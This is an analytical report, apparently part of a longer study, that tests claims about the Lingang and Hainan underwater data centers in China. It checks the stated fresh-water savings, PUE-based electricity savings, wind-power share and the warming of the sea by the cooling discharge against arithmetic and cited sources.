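Power travels at high voltage because this requires less current, which allows thinner cables and reduces losses. Chinese offshore wind farms commonly connect their turbines at 35 kilovolts. Delivering 2.3 megawatts takes about 38 amperes at that voltage, but over 3,300 at 400 volts, which is closer to what server equipment uses. With transformers on the platform, the high current travels only the last few tens of meters down to the racks.

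Every cable that enters a vessel under water needs a fitting that stays watertight for years, and these fittings are weak points. A module at Hainan can receive power and data only through such fittings. At Lingang, the cables can come up onto the platform first and enter the vessel from above, where a seal is easier to inspect.

The first customer to connect at Lingang was a telecom company's AI computing center on land, about 10 kilometers from the platform. The company uses the servers at sea to supplement its own. Light in glass fiber makes the round trip in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the two sites can work together almost as if they were in neighboring buildings.

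## How much fresh water does it save?

HiCloud claims that the Lingang facility saves about 40,000 tonnes (40 million liters) of fresh water a year. According to Guancha, project head Chen Xiyi calculated that a 2.3-megawatt data center cooled with fresh water in the traditional way would use that much, while the one at sea uses none.

The claim that the facility uses no fresh water is easy to believe, since seawater cooling replaces evaporative cooling. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025) lists a 100% cut in water use as part of the design, and Canakci also writes that the facility needs no fresh water for cooling. Knapp calls the amount "minimal", which may be more accurate if crews bring water for drinking or for rinsing salt off equipment, but the difference is trivial.

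The facility uses a lot of seawater. Soha's *Phát hiện trung tâm dữ liệu 240 triệu USD dưới đáy biển* cites a project assessment under which the facility can discharge 150 liters a second. That would be 4.7 million tonnes a year, more than 100 times the fresh water the facility is supposed to save. But the seawater goes back into the sea, so the facility withdraws it without consuming it.

The 40,000 tonnes are harder to judge because they depend on which land-based data center one compares the facility with.

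### Testing the 40,000 tonnes

Running at 2.3 megawatts all year uses about 20.1 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing 40 million liters by that gives a WUE of about 2.0 liters per kilowatt-hour.

This matches the physics of a cooling tower. Evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters, and operators commonly drain one liter for every three that evaporate, which brings the total to 2.0. The heat from a chiller's compressor would raise it to around 2.4. For a site of this size, Le and Selvaraju's estimate that evaporative cooling uses 2.15 liters more than dry cooling would give 43,000 tonnes, and the Oxford estimate for traditional cooling would give 60,000.

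So Chen's arithmetic is sound, and the estimate is a little low for a site that runs at full power and relies on evaporation all year. But many data centers run below full power and rely on evaporation for only part of the year, if at all. At 70% of full power, the same site would use 28,000 tonnes. Efficient operators also use much less water per kilowatt-hour, as the following table shows.

| Land-based comparison | Liters per kWh | Fresh water saved per year at 2.3 MW |
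|---|---|---|
| Traditional cooling (Oxford e-Research Centre) | 3 | 60,000 tonnes |
| Chen's comparison | 2.0 | 40,000 tonnes |
| Equinix average | 0.91 | 18,000 tonnes |
| Digital Realty average | 0.59 | 12,000 tonnes |
| World average, from the Rystad and IEA totals | just under 0.5 | 9,000 tonnes |
| Microsoft average | 0.27 | 5,400 tonnes |
| Meta average | 0.19 | 3,800 tonnes |
| Amazon Web Services average | 0.12 | 2,400 tonnes |
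| Dry cooling | about 0 | about 0 |

The companies' averages are probably too low for a site in Shanghai, because they include places where outside air is cool enough to cool the servers for most of the year. Shanghai's summers are hot and humid. Amazon's figure for Jakarta, which is hot and humid all year, is 2.85 liters, well above Chen's figure. A reasonable guess for a new land-based site in Shanghai is between the world average and Chen's figure, so the underwater data center probably saves between 10,000 and 40,000 tonnes of fresh water a year.

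Figures from neighboring data centers would help estimate the savings, but they are hard to get. Eric Masanet, who studies sustainability at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc thử nghiệm trung tâm dữ liệu dưới biển* that many operators, including Amazon and Microsoft, don't publish detailed data for individual sites. CleanTechnica (2026), which is skeptical of the hype around underwater data centers, accepts that they can ease pressure on local water supplies, but only compared with "some evaporative cooling approaches".

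### How many households is that?

Guancha says the 40,000 tonnes is what an ordinary household uses in about 100 years, while Soha and Báo Mới say it is what 100 households use. These claims are the same if the 100 households use the water over one year.

Both versions assume that a household uses 400 tonnes a year, or about 1,100 liters a day. That is close to the average for an American family but far too high for Shanghai, where the water tariff puts anything above 300 tonnes a year in the most expensive band. People in Chinese cities use very roughly 125 liters a day each at home, so a household of three uses about 140 tonnes a year. The 40,000 tonnes would therefore supply nearly 300 such households, so the comparison makes the saving look smaller than it is.

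### The figures for Hainan

Sources give quite different savings for the Hainan facility. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce writes that the first phase would save 26,000 tonnes of water and 3.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and Knapp attributes the same water figure to HiCloud. Noticias Ambientales' *China launches the world’s first commercial underwater data center* gives 105,000 tonnes and 122 million kilowatt-hours, and describes four modules on the seabed.

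Four modules can't save 122 million kilowatt-hours a year, because they would use only 35 million even if each drew 1 megawatt, the top of the reported range. The figure makes more sense for the whole project, which TechRadar's *A mini data center village under the sea* describes as 100 units. These would use between 440 and 880 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a saving of 122 million is plausible.

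But then the water figure looks wrong. A saving of 105,000 tonnes across 100 modules is about 1,000 tonnes per module, while 26,000 tonnes across a first phase of at most four modules is at least 6,500 per module. HiCloud may have compared the full project with a land-based site that uses much less water, or someone may have paired the electricity saving for 100 modules with the water saving for four, since 105,000 is almost exactly four times 26,000.

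The 26,000-tonne figure is the more believable of the two. At Chen's rate of 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, it corresponds to a steady load of 1.5 megawatts, about what three small modules would draw. Like the Lingang figure, though, it assumes that the alternative data center on land would use evaporative cooling all year.

### Other ways to save the water

A data center on land can avoid most freshwater use through dry cooling, which uses more electricity. For a site with the Lingang facility's load, Le and Selvaraju's range works out to an extra 6 to 15 million kilowatt-hours a year.

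The term "closed-loop cooling" does not show how much water a data center uses, because it describes only the sealed pipes inside the building. If the loop ends at a dry cooler, the site uses almost no water, but if it ends at a cooling tower, the tower evaporates as much water as it would without the closed loop.

Data centers can also use recycled wastewater, which Scientific American lists among their existing sources, along with groundwater and rivers. A cooling tower evaporates just as much recycled water as drinking water, and often needs to drain more because recycled water tends to contain more minerals. But a data center that uses recycled water doesn't compete with households for treated drinking water. Chen's 40,000 tonnes a year come to 110 tonnes a day, while a city of about 25 million people produces millions of tonnes of wastewater a day.

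An operator on the coast could also desalinate seawater. Modern plants use about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so 40,000 tonnes would take up to 160,000 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the facility's electricity. Dry cooling uses 140 to 340 kilowatt-hours for each tonne of water it saves. Desalination has its own problems, including the brine it leaves behind, and a small plant would be less efficient than a big one. But anywhere with enough sea for an underwater data center also has enough for desalination, so the freshwater saving alone can be worth only a fairly small amount.

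### Why not pipe the sea ashore?

The closest alternative to an underwater data center is one on the coast that pumps in seawater for cooling. Kshetri (2026), in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, gives the example of SIN01, an AI data center in Sines, Portugal, that cools its servers with Atlantic water and returns it about 1 degree Celsius warmer. Google has used seawater to cool a data center in a former paper mill in Hamina, Finland, since 2011, and coastal power stations have used seawater for cooling for much longer.

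A data center on land that is cooled with seawater can save as much fresh water as the Lingang facility does, because seawater absorbs the heat in both cases.

Putting the servers in the sea saves some pumping. Pumps on shore would use about 1.4% of the site's power, roughly twice the estimate for Lingang, if the height of the building and friction in a long pipe added up to the equivalent of lifting the water 20 meters. A site that warms the water by only 1 degree, as Sines does, has to move five times as much water as one that warms it by 5 degrees, so the layout of its pipes matters more.

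The underwater site also needs less land. Guancha reports that 2.3 megawatts of capacity requires 200 square meters of land with the underwater design and 2,000 with a conventional one. The saving has some value in an expensive city, but even the conventional design takes up less than a third of a soccer field.

A building on shore might need a long intake pipe to reach water that is deep enough at low tide, because much of the coast around Shanghai is wide mudflats. Silt would be as much of a problem as it is at Lingang. But technicians could drive to the site to clean the heat exchangers and replace servers, without needing a boat.

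Floating data centers fall between land-based and underwater ones. Kshetri reports that Keppel, an infrastructure company in Singapore, began building a four-story one in 2026 and plans to open it in 2028. It will use seawater for cooling to reduce its reliance on treated water, and its servers will stay above the surface.

So the claimed water savings are a good argument for cooling with seawater but a weak one for submerging the servers. Submerging them needs other reasons, such as reliability, land or being close to wind turbines.

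### A small share of a large total

Even if Chen's figure is right, 40 million liters is less than 0.1% of the roughly 50 billion liters that China's data centers use on site each year. That total is a rough estimate based on China's share of electricity use. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) cites an IEA finding that China accounted for 25% of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024, and a quarter of Le and Selvaraju's world total for water would be about 56 billion liters. Li Zhen, the Tsinghua professor interviewed by China Daily, puts the electricity use of China's data centers at 250 billion kilowatt-hours a year, two and a half times the IEA's estimate. If Li is right, the water total is probably above 100 billion liters and Lingang's share is even smaller.

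Large data centers in the United States need up to 5 million gallons (19 million liters) of water a day, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Data Drain*. A site using that much would consume Lingang's claimed annual saving in about two days.

The planned expansion to 24 megawatts would raise the saving to about 420,000 tonnes a year by Chen's method, a little under 1% of the national estimate. The design would have to spread much further to matter nationally. Putting a tenth of the growth that the IEA expects in China's data centers by 2030 under the sea would take about 870 facilities the size of today's Lingang. Together they would save about 9 billion liters a year at the world average rate, or 35 billion at Chen's.

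Data centers also account for a small share of total water demand. Arup's *Data Centre Futures* attributes 70% of freshwater use to agriculture, 20% to industry and 10% to households. A hectare of rice can use 8,000 tonnes of water or more in a season, so 40,000 tonnes would irrigate about five hectares.

### Where would the saving matter most?

Shanghai lies at the mouth of the Yangtze, which carries an average of about 28,000 tonnes of water a second. The claimed annual saving equals less than two seconds of that flow. The city's problem is water quality rather than quantity. The river collects pollution on its way to the coast, and in dry spells salt water pushes up the estuary toward the city's reservoirs, as it did during the drought of 2022. Saving treated water is useful at such times, but 110 tonnes a day is about 0.004% of what Shanghai's residents use at home.

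The same saving would matter more in the north, where Beijing and Tianjin rely heavily on water that canals bring more than 1,000 kilometers from the south. Guancha reports that the facility's designers also want to put modules in the waters around the Bohai Sea, the gulf nearest those two cities. The Bohai is colder than the sea off Shanghai for much of the year, which helps with cooling, although parts of it freeze in winter.

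The government wants many new data centers to go in the driest parts of China, which are inland. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* describes this policy of moving data centers west, where land and renewable energy are abundant. Seawater cooling isn't practical there, but dry cooling often is, because much of the region is cold for a good part of the year and dry cooling takes less extra electricity when the air is cold.

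Other countries have a similar mismatch. Scientific American cites an investigation that found companies had put many data centers in very dry places, including Arizona, parts of Spain and the Middle East, because dry air lowers the risk of moisture damage. Arizona has no coast, and the Persian Gulf can exceed 30°C in summer, which makes it a poor coolant for air-cooled servers. Seawater cooling suits coastal cities that are short of fresh water but have a reasonably cool sea, and there are fewer of those than the attention to data centers' water use might suggest.

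### Water used to generate the electricity

Generating a data center's electricity can use as much water as cooling it. Coal supplies much of eastern China's power, and a coal plant with cooling towers consumes roughly 2 liters of fresh water per kilowatt-hour. A coastal plant that uses seawater consumes much less. On coal power, the Lingang facility's electricity would therefore take up to 40,000 tonnes of fresh water a year. The United Nations University's world average of nearly 10 liters per kilowatt-hour would put the total at about 200,000 tonnes, five times Chen's figure, but that average is a poor guide to eastern China.

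Wind turbines use almost no fresh water, so running on wind could as much as double the saving that Chen claims. This extra saving comes from the turbines, so a data center on land that bought the same wind power would get it too. If the wind farm would otherwise have sold that electricity to the grid, other power plants have to replace it, and some of them use water.

A dry-cooled site of the same size would need more electricity than the underwater one. If coal plants with cooling towers supplied the extra electricity, they would consume 12,000 to 30,000 tonnes of water a year. If it came from wind power, the underwater site would save electricity but almost no water.

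## How much electricity does it save, and is it really wind-powered?

The Lingang facility's developers claim that it uses 22.8% less electricity than a data center on land, according to offshoreWIND.biz. In 2025, HiCloud told Scientific American that the saving was at least 30%, citing an assessment it had carried out with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Yang Haosen, an electrical engineer at Dalian University of Technology, estimates in Báo Mới that putting a data center under the sea saves 18 to 28%.

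The assessment can't be based on measurements of the Lingang facility in operation, because HiCloud was still building it when the article came out. All three figures look like calculations, and the result depends mostly on the land-based data center chosen for comparison.

### One formula behind the claims

Since PUE is total electricity divided by IT electricity, the saving for the same servers doing the same work follows from the two sites' PUEs:

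Saving = 1 − (PUE under the sea ÷ PUE on land)

The developers say the Lingang facility has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15. To use 22.8% less electricity than a data center on land, it would have to be compared with one that has a PUE of 1.49 (1 − 1.15 ÷ 1.49 = 0.228). For a saving of 30%, the data center on land would need a PUE of 1.64.

Yang's estimated saving of 18 to 28% corresponds to PUEs of 1.40 to 1.60 for data centers on land. Huanqiu gives the same range, so Yang's estimate probably comes from the same calculation and isn't independent evidence.

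Li Zhen, the Tsinghua professor, told China Daily that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data center and would take about a tenth under the sea. If cooling were the only overhead, the PUEs would be 1.50 and 1.11, a saving of 26%. Li's estimate for the whole country is lower. Moving all of China's data centers under the sea would save about 50 of the 250 billion kilowatt-hours they use, or 20%, though this is hypothetical because many of them are far inland.

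The largest claim comes from MERICS, which calls the Hainan facility 40 to 60% more power efficient than traditional ones. If its PUE is also about 1.15, a 40% cut in total electricity would require a PUE of 1.92 on land, and a 60% cut would require almost 2.9. Few modern data centers have a PUE that high. The figure makes more sense if it covers only the electricity for cooling, which falls by about 60% in Li's national estimate.

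ESG News' *China's $226 Million Undersea Data Center Cuts Land And Water Use* cites the developers' figure of 61 million kilowatt-hours saved a year, which seems to be the 22.8% saving converted to kilowatt-hours. A 24-megawatt facility running at full power all year uses 210 million kilowatt-hours. If that is 22.8% less than a land-based site would use, the land-based site would use 272 million, or 62 million more. By the same method, the 2.3 megawatts that HiCloud has built would save about 6 million kilowatt-hours a year.

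### Has anyone measured the 1.15?

Lin-gang Special Area described the PUE of 1.15 as a design limit in 2025, and so did Huanqiu in April 2026, after the facility had opened. Other reports present it as a result. offshoreWIND.biz writes that the PUE stays at around 1.15, and the state news site China.org.cn wrote on May 9, 2026, in *"Embed" data centers deep in the sea for greener computing power*, that it had "already dropped below 1.15".

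The facility started in February, so any meter readings taken by May 9 cover only about three months, all before the summer. Nobody can have a measured full-year average before February 2027.

The target is plausible but leaves little margin. At a PUE of 1.15, 13% of the electricity goes to everything other than the IT equipment. If cooling takes a tenth of the total, as Li estimates, only 3% remains for transformers, lighting and the battery systems that protect the servers from power cuts, and the battery systems alone often lose that much.

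PUE also tends to rise when a data center is partly empty, because transformers and pumps use some power however many servers are running. In hot weather, PUE can look better even though the site is using more electricity, because the fans inside the servers spin faster when the room gets warmer, and PUE counts their electricity as IT use.

Small errors in the facility's PUE matter most when it is compared with an efficient site. If its yearly average turned out to be 1.20, the saving would fall from 23% to 19% against a site with a PUE of 1.49, but from 8% to 4% against one with a PUE of 1.25.

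### What would a new data center on land use?

The developers' implied figure of 1.49 is close to the average for Chinese data centers a few years ago. Yuan reports that the national average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 by the end of a three-year government plan that began in 2021. But a company that needs more servers today has to choose between new sites, and China requires those to have a lower figure.

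The rules come from several plans, and accounts of them differ slightly. The government's 2024 action plan aimed for an average below 1.5 across all data centers by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024). The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data center operators, gives a limit of 1.3 for new large sites and 1.25 for new or retrofitted ones in the national hubs, the regions where the government wants to concentrate computing. For 2026 to 2030, Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity* reports stricter limits of 1.25 for new "mega-scale" projects and 1.2 in the hubs.

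One of the hubs is the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai. These limits may not apply to a site as small as the Lingang facility, but they are a good guide to the large data centers that companies could build on land instead.

Some sites on land already come close to 1.15 or beat it. China's National Data Administration puts the average for data center clusters in the hubs at about 1.3 and the best site at 1.04, according to Huanqiu. A collection of case studies on the Beijing city government's website gives a 2023 PUE of 1.17 for an Alibaba data center in Zhejiang, which borders Shanghai and has similarly hot, humid summers.

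A data center in the tropics can be fairly efficient. *海南自贸港国际数据中心二期交付 年可节电约3500万度* (Wang, Zhou and Shi, 2026) describes a China Mobile data center in Haikou, the capital of Hainan, with a calculated yearly average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.295. Its engineers raised the temperature of the chilled water supply from 16°C to 20°C, so the chillers use roughly 12% less energy for the same cooling, and outdoor air can supply 41% of the cooling instead of 13%.

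The table applies the formula to each of these sites and limits, assuming that the Lingang facility achieves 1.15 and draws 2.3 megawatts all year.

| Land-based comparison | PUE | Saving under the sea | Million kWh saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by HiCloud's "at least 30%" | 1.64 | 30% | 8.6 |
| Implied by the developers' 22.8% | 1.49 | 23% | 6.0 |
| National average after the three-year plan | 1.48 | 22% | 5.8 |
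| Average in the hub clusters | 1.3 | 12% | 2.6 |
| China Mobile, Haikou | 1.295 | 11% | 2.5 |
| Limit for new mega-scale sites | 1.25 | 8% | 1.8 |
| Limit for new sites in the hubs | 1.2 | 4% | 0.9 |
| Alibaba, Zhejiang | 1.17 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Best site in the hubs | 1.04 | −11% | −1.9 |

A saving of about 4 to 12% is therefore more realistic than 22.8% when the comparison is with a new, well-run site on land. The real saving could be larger, since operators on land can miss their targets too. It could also be smaller if the Lingang facility's PUE rises above 1.15 in summer.

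The savings in electricity and water also have to be measured against the same land-based site. A site with a low PUE often achieves it by evaporating water, so moving its servers into the sea saves a lot of water but little electricity. If the site uses dry cooling instead, adding Rystad's lowest estimate for it, 0.30 kilowatt-hours, to a PUE of 1.2 gives 1.5, and the underwater site would save 23% of the electricity but almost no water. The developers would achieve both of the savings they advertise only in comparison with an inefficient site that also evaporates water all year.

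PUE also does not account for reused heat. The Haikou data center can produce 150,000 tonnes of hot water a year for a neighboring school of 3,000 people, according to Wang and colleagues. Warming that much water by 35 degrees takes about 6 million kilowatt-hours of heat. The Lingang facility releases all its heat into the sea.

### What "wind-powered" can mean

HiCloud's claims about wind power have varied a little. In June 2025, Xinhua reported that Su Yang, the general manager, expected "zero carbon emissions". That year, Lin-gang Special Area put the share of green electricity at over 90%, while a HiCloud spokesperson told Scientific American that the nearby wind farm would supply 97%. Most reports since then, including Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026), give over 95%.

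HiCloud gives these figures without explaining how it calculates them. The wind power share could be based on the data center's cable connections, its electricity contracts or its supply in each hour, and these methods can give quite different results.

A physical connection is a cable between the turbines and the servers. Electricity flows to whatever is drawing power nearby, so while the turbines are turning, a data center on the same cables runs mostly on their output. The Lingang facility appears to have such a connection. Huanqiu reports that the first phase included two 35-kilovolt cables and a rebuilt control center on shore. One cable of that voltage could carry the planned 24 megawatts at about 400 amperes, so the second is probably a backup.

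A contractual purchase of wind power is an accounting arrangement. The buyer pays for a certain amount of electricity, the wind farm feeds that amount into the grid at some point, and a certificate prevents anyone else from claiming it. The buyer and the wind farm can be hundreds of kilometers apart. If a data center uses 20 million kilowatt-hours in a year and buys 19 million this way, it can report 95% green electricity even if coal plants power its servers on every calm night.

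Hour-by-hour matching is stricter. Wind power counts only if the turbines generate it in the same hour that the servers use it, so a surplus on a windy afternoon can't make up for a shortage that night.

HiCloud contracts to buy its green electricity through the state grid at the standard commercial rate of about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Caixin Global's summary of *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (Fan, 2026). That is more than double the direct cost of the wind farm's supply. China Daily describes Lingang's wind power as bypassing the usual grid routes, but that is not true of the contracts. Caixin labels its summary as AI-generated, so the exact price deserves some caution.

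Both accounts can be true. Power can travel 500 meters from a turbine to the platform while the bill goes through the grid company. Commercial rates in China include transmission fees and various public charges on top of the price of generating the electricity, which would explain most of the difference. For a facility that uses 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, the difference comes to more than 7 million yuan.

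The Shanghai Municipal Government defines "green power direct connection" as a dedicated line that connects a wind, solar or biomass plant directly to its users rather than through the public grid. The Lingang facility only partly fits this definition because it is also connected to the onshore grid. Industry insiders told Caixin that real point-to-point purchasing could make the second phase much cheaper to run, which implies that the first phase doesn't have it.

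### When the wind drops

The neighboring wind farm produces far more electricity than the data center uses. Huanqiu reports that the farm has a capacity of 200 megawatts and generates over 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 57 megawatts. The Lingang facility uses about 4% of that average output. At any given moment it needs only 1.2% of the farm's capacity, so even a light wind is enough to power it.

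Turbines usually start at a wind speed of about 3 meters a second. If the wind at the site averages 7 meters a second, which would roughly fit the farm's output, it would fall below 3 meters a second a little over a tenth of the time under a standard statistical model. The wind farm could then supply the data center directly in roughly 90% of hours, or slightly fewer. The early figure of over 90% is believable even if it is measured hour by hour. A share of 95 to 97% looks somewhat high for an hourly measure, though the data center could easily reach it over a full year by buying enough wind power.

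In calm hours, the electricity has to come from the onshore grid. Yuan cites an IEA estimate that coal provides about 70% of the supply in eastern China, where most of the country's data centers are. If the facility took a tenth of its electricity from the grid, it would draw 2 million kilowatt-hours a year from it, so Su's claim of "zero carbon emissions" doesn't hold. The diesel generators are for times when both the wind farm and the grid fail, and they probably supply very little over a year.

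Batteries could cover some of the calm hours, but running 2.3 megawatts for one windless day takes 55,000 kilowatt-hours of storage. Operators could also send computing work elsewhere. In a May 2026 test described by Caixin Global, China Telecom sent tasks from Lingang to a data center in Karamay, more than 4,000 kilometers away in the far west, and cut the power load at the Shanghai end by 75%. Such transfers remain mostly experimental, partly because advanced chips are scarce and no market price rewards companies for shifting their work.

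Wind would cover a smaller share of the electricity for the full 24-megawatt plan unless HiCloud connected more turbines. The larger facility would use electricity equal to about 42% of the wind farm's annual output and constantly need power equal to 12% of the farm's capacity. On the same assumptions about the wind, the farm would produce too little power roughly a third of the time and could directly supply only about three-quarters of the facility's electricity.

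### Does the project add clean power?

Even perfect hourly matching wouldn't prove that the data center reduces emissions. Huanqiu lists a control center, a server vessel and cables as built in the first phase, but no turbines. The wind farm would presumably have sold the same electricity to the grid without the data center. Now that the servers use it, other power plants have to generate more for everyone else, and in eastern China many of those plants burn coal.

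China.org.cn claims that the facility cuts carbon emissions by about 12,000 tonnes a year. Dividing that by the facility's 20 million kilowatt-hours gives about 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for a grid that runs largely on coal. The claim therefore seems to depend on counting almost all the facility's electricity as carbon-free and crediting the data center for it. If the wind power would have reached the grid anyway, only the electricity saved by better cooling counts. That would cut emissions by about 3,600 tonnes a year using the developers' 22.8% saving, or about 1,100 tonnes compared with a new site with a PUE of 1.25.

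Hu Zhenyu, who directs a Chinese institute for sustainable development and the marine economy, counters in Báo Mới that underwater data centers can use surplus renewable power where wind farms produce more than people can use or store. Grid operators there tell wind farms to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. A data center that uses the surplus doesn't divert power from other users, so no coal plant has to make up the difference.

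The argument is sound where there is a surplus, but Shanghai is a poor example. Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that curtailment is worst in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, far from the East China Sea. In Lingang, electricity use rose by nearly 30% in the first five months of 2026, mostly because of data centers, according to Caixin Global. With demand growing that fast, the district can probably use nearly all the wind power that reaches it.

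Timing also limits the benefit, because the servers run day and night while surplus wind power is intermittent. If the wind farm had to curtail its output in 5% of hours, a data center with a steady load would get only about 5% of its electricity from the surplus. To use much more, it would have to run extra computing when power is abundant and cut back when it isn't, as in China Telecom's test, but owners of expensive AI chips have little reason to leave them idle.

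Buying green power can still help indirectly by making wind farms more profitable, which encourages companies to build more. But a data center on land can do this too. New data centers in the national hubs have a target of 80% green electricity, and am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* lists trading between provinces and direct connection among the ways to meet it. Yuan notes that trading between provinces is difficult because renewable output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. Offshore wind avoids much of this difficulty for a coastal city, whether the servers are underwater or a few kilometers inland.

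The case for the project would be stronger if the second phase came with its own new turbines, which would add clean power provided that the developer wouldn't have built them anyway. At the neighboring farm's rate of output, supplying 24 megawatts on average would take about 84 megawatts of new turbines, and the site would still need the grid or storage on calm days. Shanghai aims to have 500 megawatts of directly connected wind, solar and biomass capacity by 2030, and authorities across China had approved 99 direct-connection projects, totaling 34,050 megawatts, by April 2026.

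## What does the warm water do to the sea?

Nearly all the electricity the Lingang facility uses ends up as heat in the sea. At its present size, it probably warms the water noticeably only within a few tens of meters of its outlet, where animals that can't move away may suffer in summer. If expanded to 24 megawatts as planned, it would release about ten times as much heat.

### How much heat is it?

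The most useful figures come from the project's assessment document. According to Báo Mới, it gives a discharge of up to 150 liters a second, about 5°C warmer than the water the pumps take in. The heat in that discharge is:

Heat per second = flow × density × specific heat × temperature rise

Seawater's specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by 1°C, is about 3,990 joules. A liter of seawater weighs about 1.025 kilograms, so warming 150 liters a second by 5°C takes 150 × 1.025 × 3,990 × 5, or about 3.1 million joules a second (3.1 megawatts).

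The result fits a facility with 2.3 megawatts of servers. At a PUE of 1.15, such a facility would draw about 2.6 megawatts in total. The result is about half a megawatt higher, which is a reasonable margin for a document that gives maximum values. With the pumps at full flow, 2.6 megawatts would warm the water by 4.3 degrees.

The seawater is 5 degrees warmer than normal only as it leaves the pipe. One liter of it mixed with four liters of the surrounding sea makes five liters that are 1 degree warmer. Mixed with 49 liters, it makes 50 liters that are 0.1 degrees warmer.

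The tide usually brings plenty of water to dilute the facility's heat. A current of half a meter a second, which is moderate for this coast, carries about 70,000 liters a second past a vessel 14 meters wide in 10 meters of water. The heat would warm that water by about 0.01 degrees if it spread evenly.

The current almost stops several times a day, and warm water can then collect. The facility discharges 270 cubic meters in half an hour. Once this water has mixed enough to be only 1 degree warmer than the sea, it fills 1,350 cubic meters, a patch about 13 meters across if it reaches from the surface to the seabed. Warm water is slightly lighter, so the real patch would probably be wider and shallower, which is better for animals on the seabed than for the barnacles and oysters on the platform's legs.

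The heat eventually escapes into the air. Each square meter of sea surface gives off very roughly 40 watts more for every degree the water is warmer than usual. Even if no current carried heat away, 3.1 megawatts spread over one square kilometer would warm the water there by less than 0.1 degrees.

### What have the companies measured?

HiCloud says that in a test at sea, the water warmed by less than 1 degree within 2 meters of the heat exchanger. Báo Mới notes that the date is unclear, and the test may not have been at Lingang.

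In 2025, HiCloud's spokesperson Li Langping told Scientific American that a test pod in the Pearl River had also warmed the surrounding water by less than one degree in 2020. Highlander, HiCloud's parent company, told AFP that a 2020 assessment, which it called independent, had found that the water around its test project near Zhuhai stayed well below acceptable temperature thresholds (*China trials 'energy-saving' underwater data centres*, 2025). This was presumably the same test, since Zhuhai is at the mouth of the Pearl River. According to Kshetri, HiCloud has also reported a rise of less than one degree near the Hainan facility.

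A rise of under 1 degree so close to the exchanger is possible at Lingang, but it depends on the design of the outlet. By a standard rule for jets in still water, a stream is diluted fivefold after traveling about 18 times the width of its opening. That distance is more than 5 meters for a single pipe 30 centimeters wide, and a little under 2 meters for ten openings each 10 centimeters wide. The middle of each jet takes longer to cool than the jet as a whole.

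The company has also given a maximum rise of 2 degrees at the outlet of its Hainan modules, a figure the news agency IANS cites in *China's subsea data centres pose ecological hazard*. This can be consistent with the 5 degrees at Lingang, because an operator can reduce the rise by pumping more water. Carrying away 1 megawatt of heat with a rise of 2 degrees takes about 120 liters of water a second, nearly as much as the whole Lingang facility discharges.

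Microsoft's researchers gave a much lower figure, writing that water just meters downstream of a Project Natick vessel would warm by "a few thousandths of a degree" at most. That is believable, but the vessel off Scotland drew only about 240 kilowatts, roughly a thirteenth of the heat in Lingang's discharge, and it sat in an area with strong tides. The figure also doesn't cover the water right at the outlet.

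These figures come from the companies that built the vessels, and they may all describe facilities smaller than Lingang. Better evidence would come from thermometers at several depths and distances from the Lingang outlet, recording for a whole summer, including the minutes when the tide turns.

### What does Chinese law allow?

China limits how much human activity may warm the sea, and the limits depend on the class of the sea area, as Tang, Shang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Ecological impacts of coastal power plants associated with once-through cooling in China and mitigation*. Under the 1997 seawater quality standard, classes 1 and 2 include fishing grounds, nature reserves, fish farms and bathing beaches, and classes 3 and 4 include industrial areas and ports.

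| Class of sea area | Largest rise allowed in summer | Largest rise allowed in other seasons | Seawater needed per liter of 5°C discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1°C | 2°C | 4 liters in summer, 1.5 in other seasons |
| 3 and 4 | 4°C | 4°C | 0.25 liters |

Lingang's discharge exceeds all of these limits as it leaves the pipe. It can still be legal, because regulators usually allow a mixing zone around an outlet and apply the limits only beyond its edge. Whether the facility complies therefore depends on the class of the surrounding water and the size of the zone. The discharge mixes quickly, so even a small zone would probably be enough.

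According to the assessment document, the discharge is fairly small, mixes quickly and has no significant effect on the marine environment. The arithmetic is consistent with the claims about size and mixing. Whether the effect is significant also depends on what lives near the outlet and how it copes with August temperatures.

These limits apply to temperature, not total heat. An operator can meet a stricter limit by pumping more water, so that the same heat warms each liter less. Doubling Lingang's flow would halve the temperature rise to 2.5 degrees, but twice as many small animals would pass through the pumps.

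### What happens to animals in the pumps?

Seawater is full of fish eggs, larvae and other tiny animals. At a coastal power station, screens with holes about a centimeter wide stop larger fish, often injuring or killing them. Smaller animals pass through the cooling system. There, pumps batter them, the water suddenly heats up, and the chlorine that operators add to keep the pipes clean can poison them. Tang and colleagues write that the combined stress may kill everything that passes through.

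For a rough national estimate, Tang and colleagues assume that each cubic meter of seawater contains one fish egg or larva, although some coastal waters contain hundreds. At that density, Lingang's pumps would take in 4.7 million eggs and larvae a year if they ran at full flow all year. Most would have died young anyway. At the lower of the two survival rates the researchers cite, 1% would otherwise have grown into young fish, so the loss would be about 47,000 young fish a year.

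Another way to estimate the damage is by the weight of fish lost. Tang and colleagues draw on a study of a power station in the Zhoushan islands, south of Lingang, that implies a loss of 35 tonnes of fishery resources for every 100 million cubic meters of cooling water. A study of a liquefied natural gas terminal implies 173 tonnes. At these rates, the Lingang facility would cause a loss of between 1.6 and 8 tonnes a year.

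The lower figure is probably the better guide because it comes from Zhoushan, which is close to Lingang. Chlorine accounts for about a quarter of the loss at Zhoushan, so the damage at Lingang would be smaller if HiCloud keeps its pipes clean without it. An onshore data center cooled with seawater would have the same problem.

### The nuclear plant at Daya Bay

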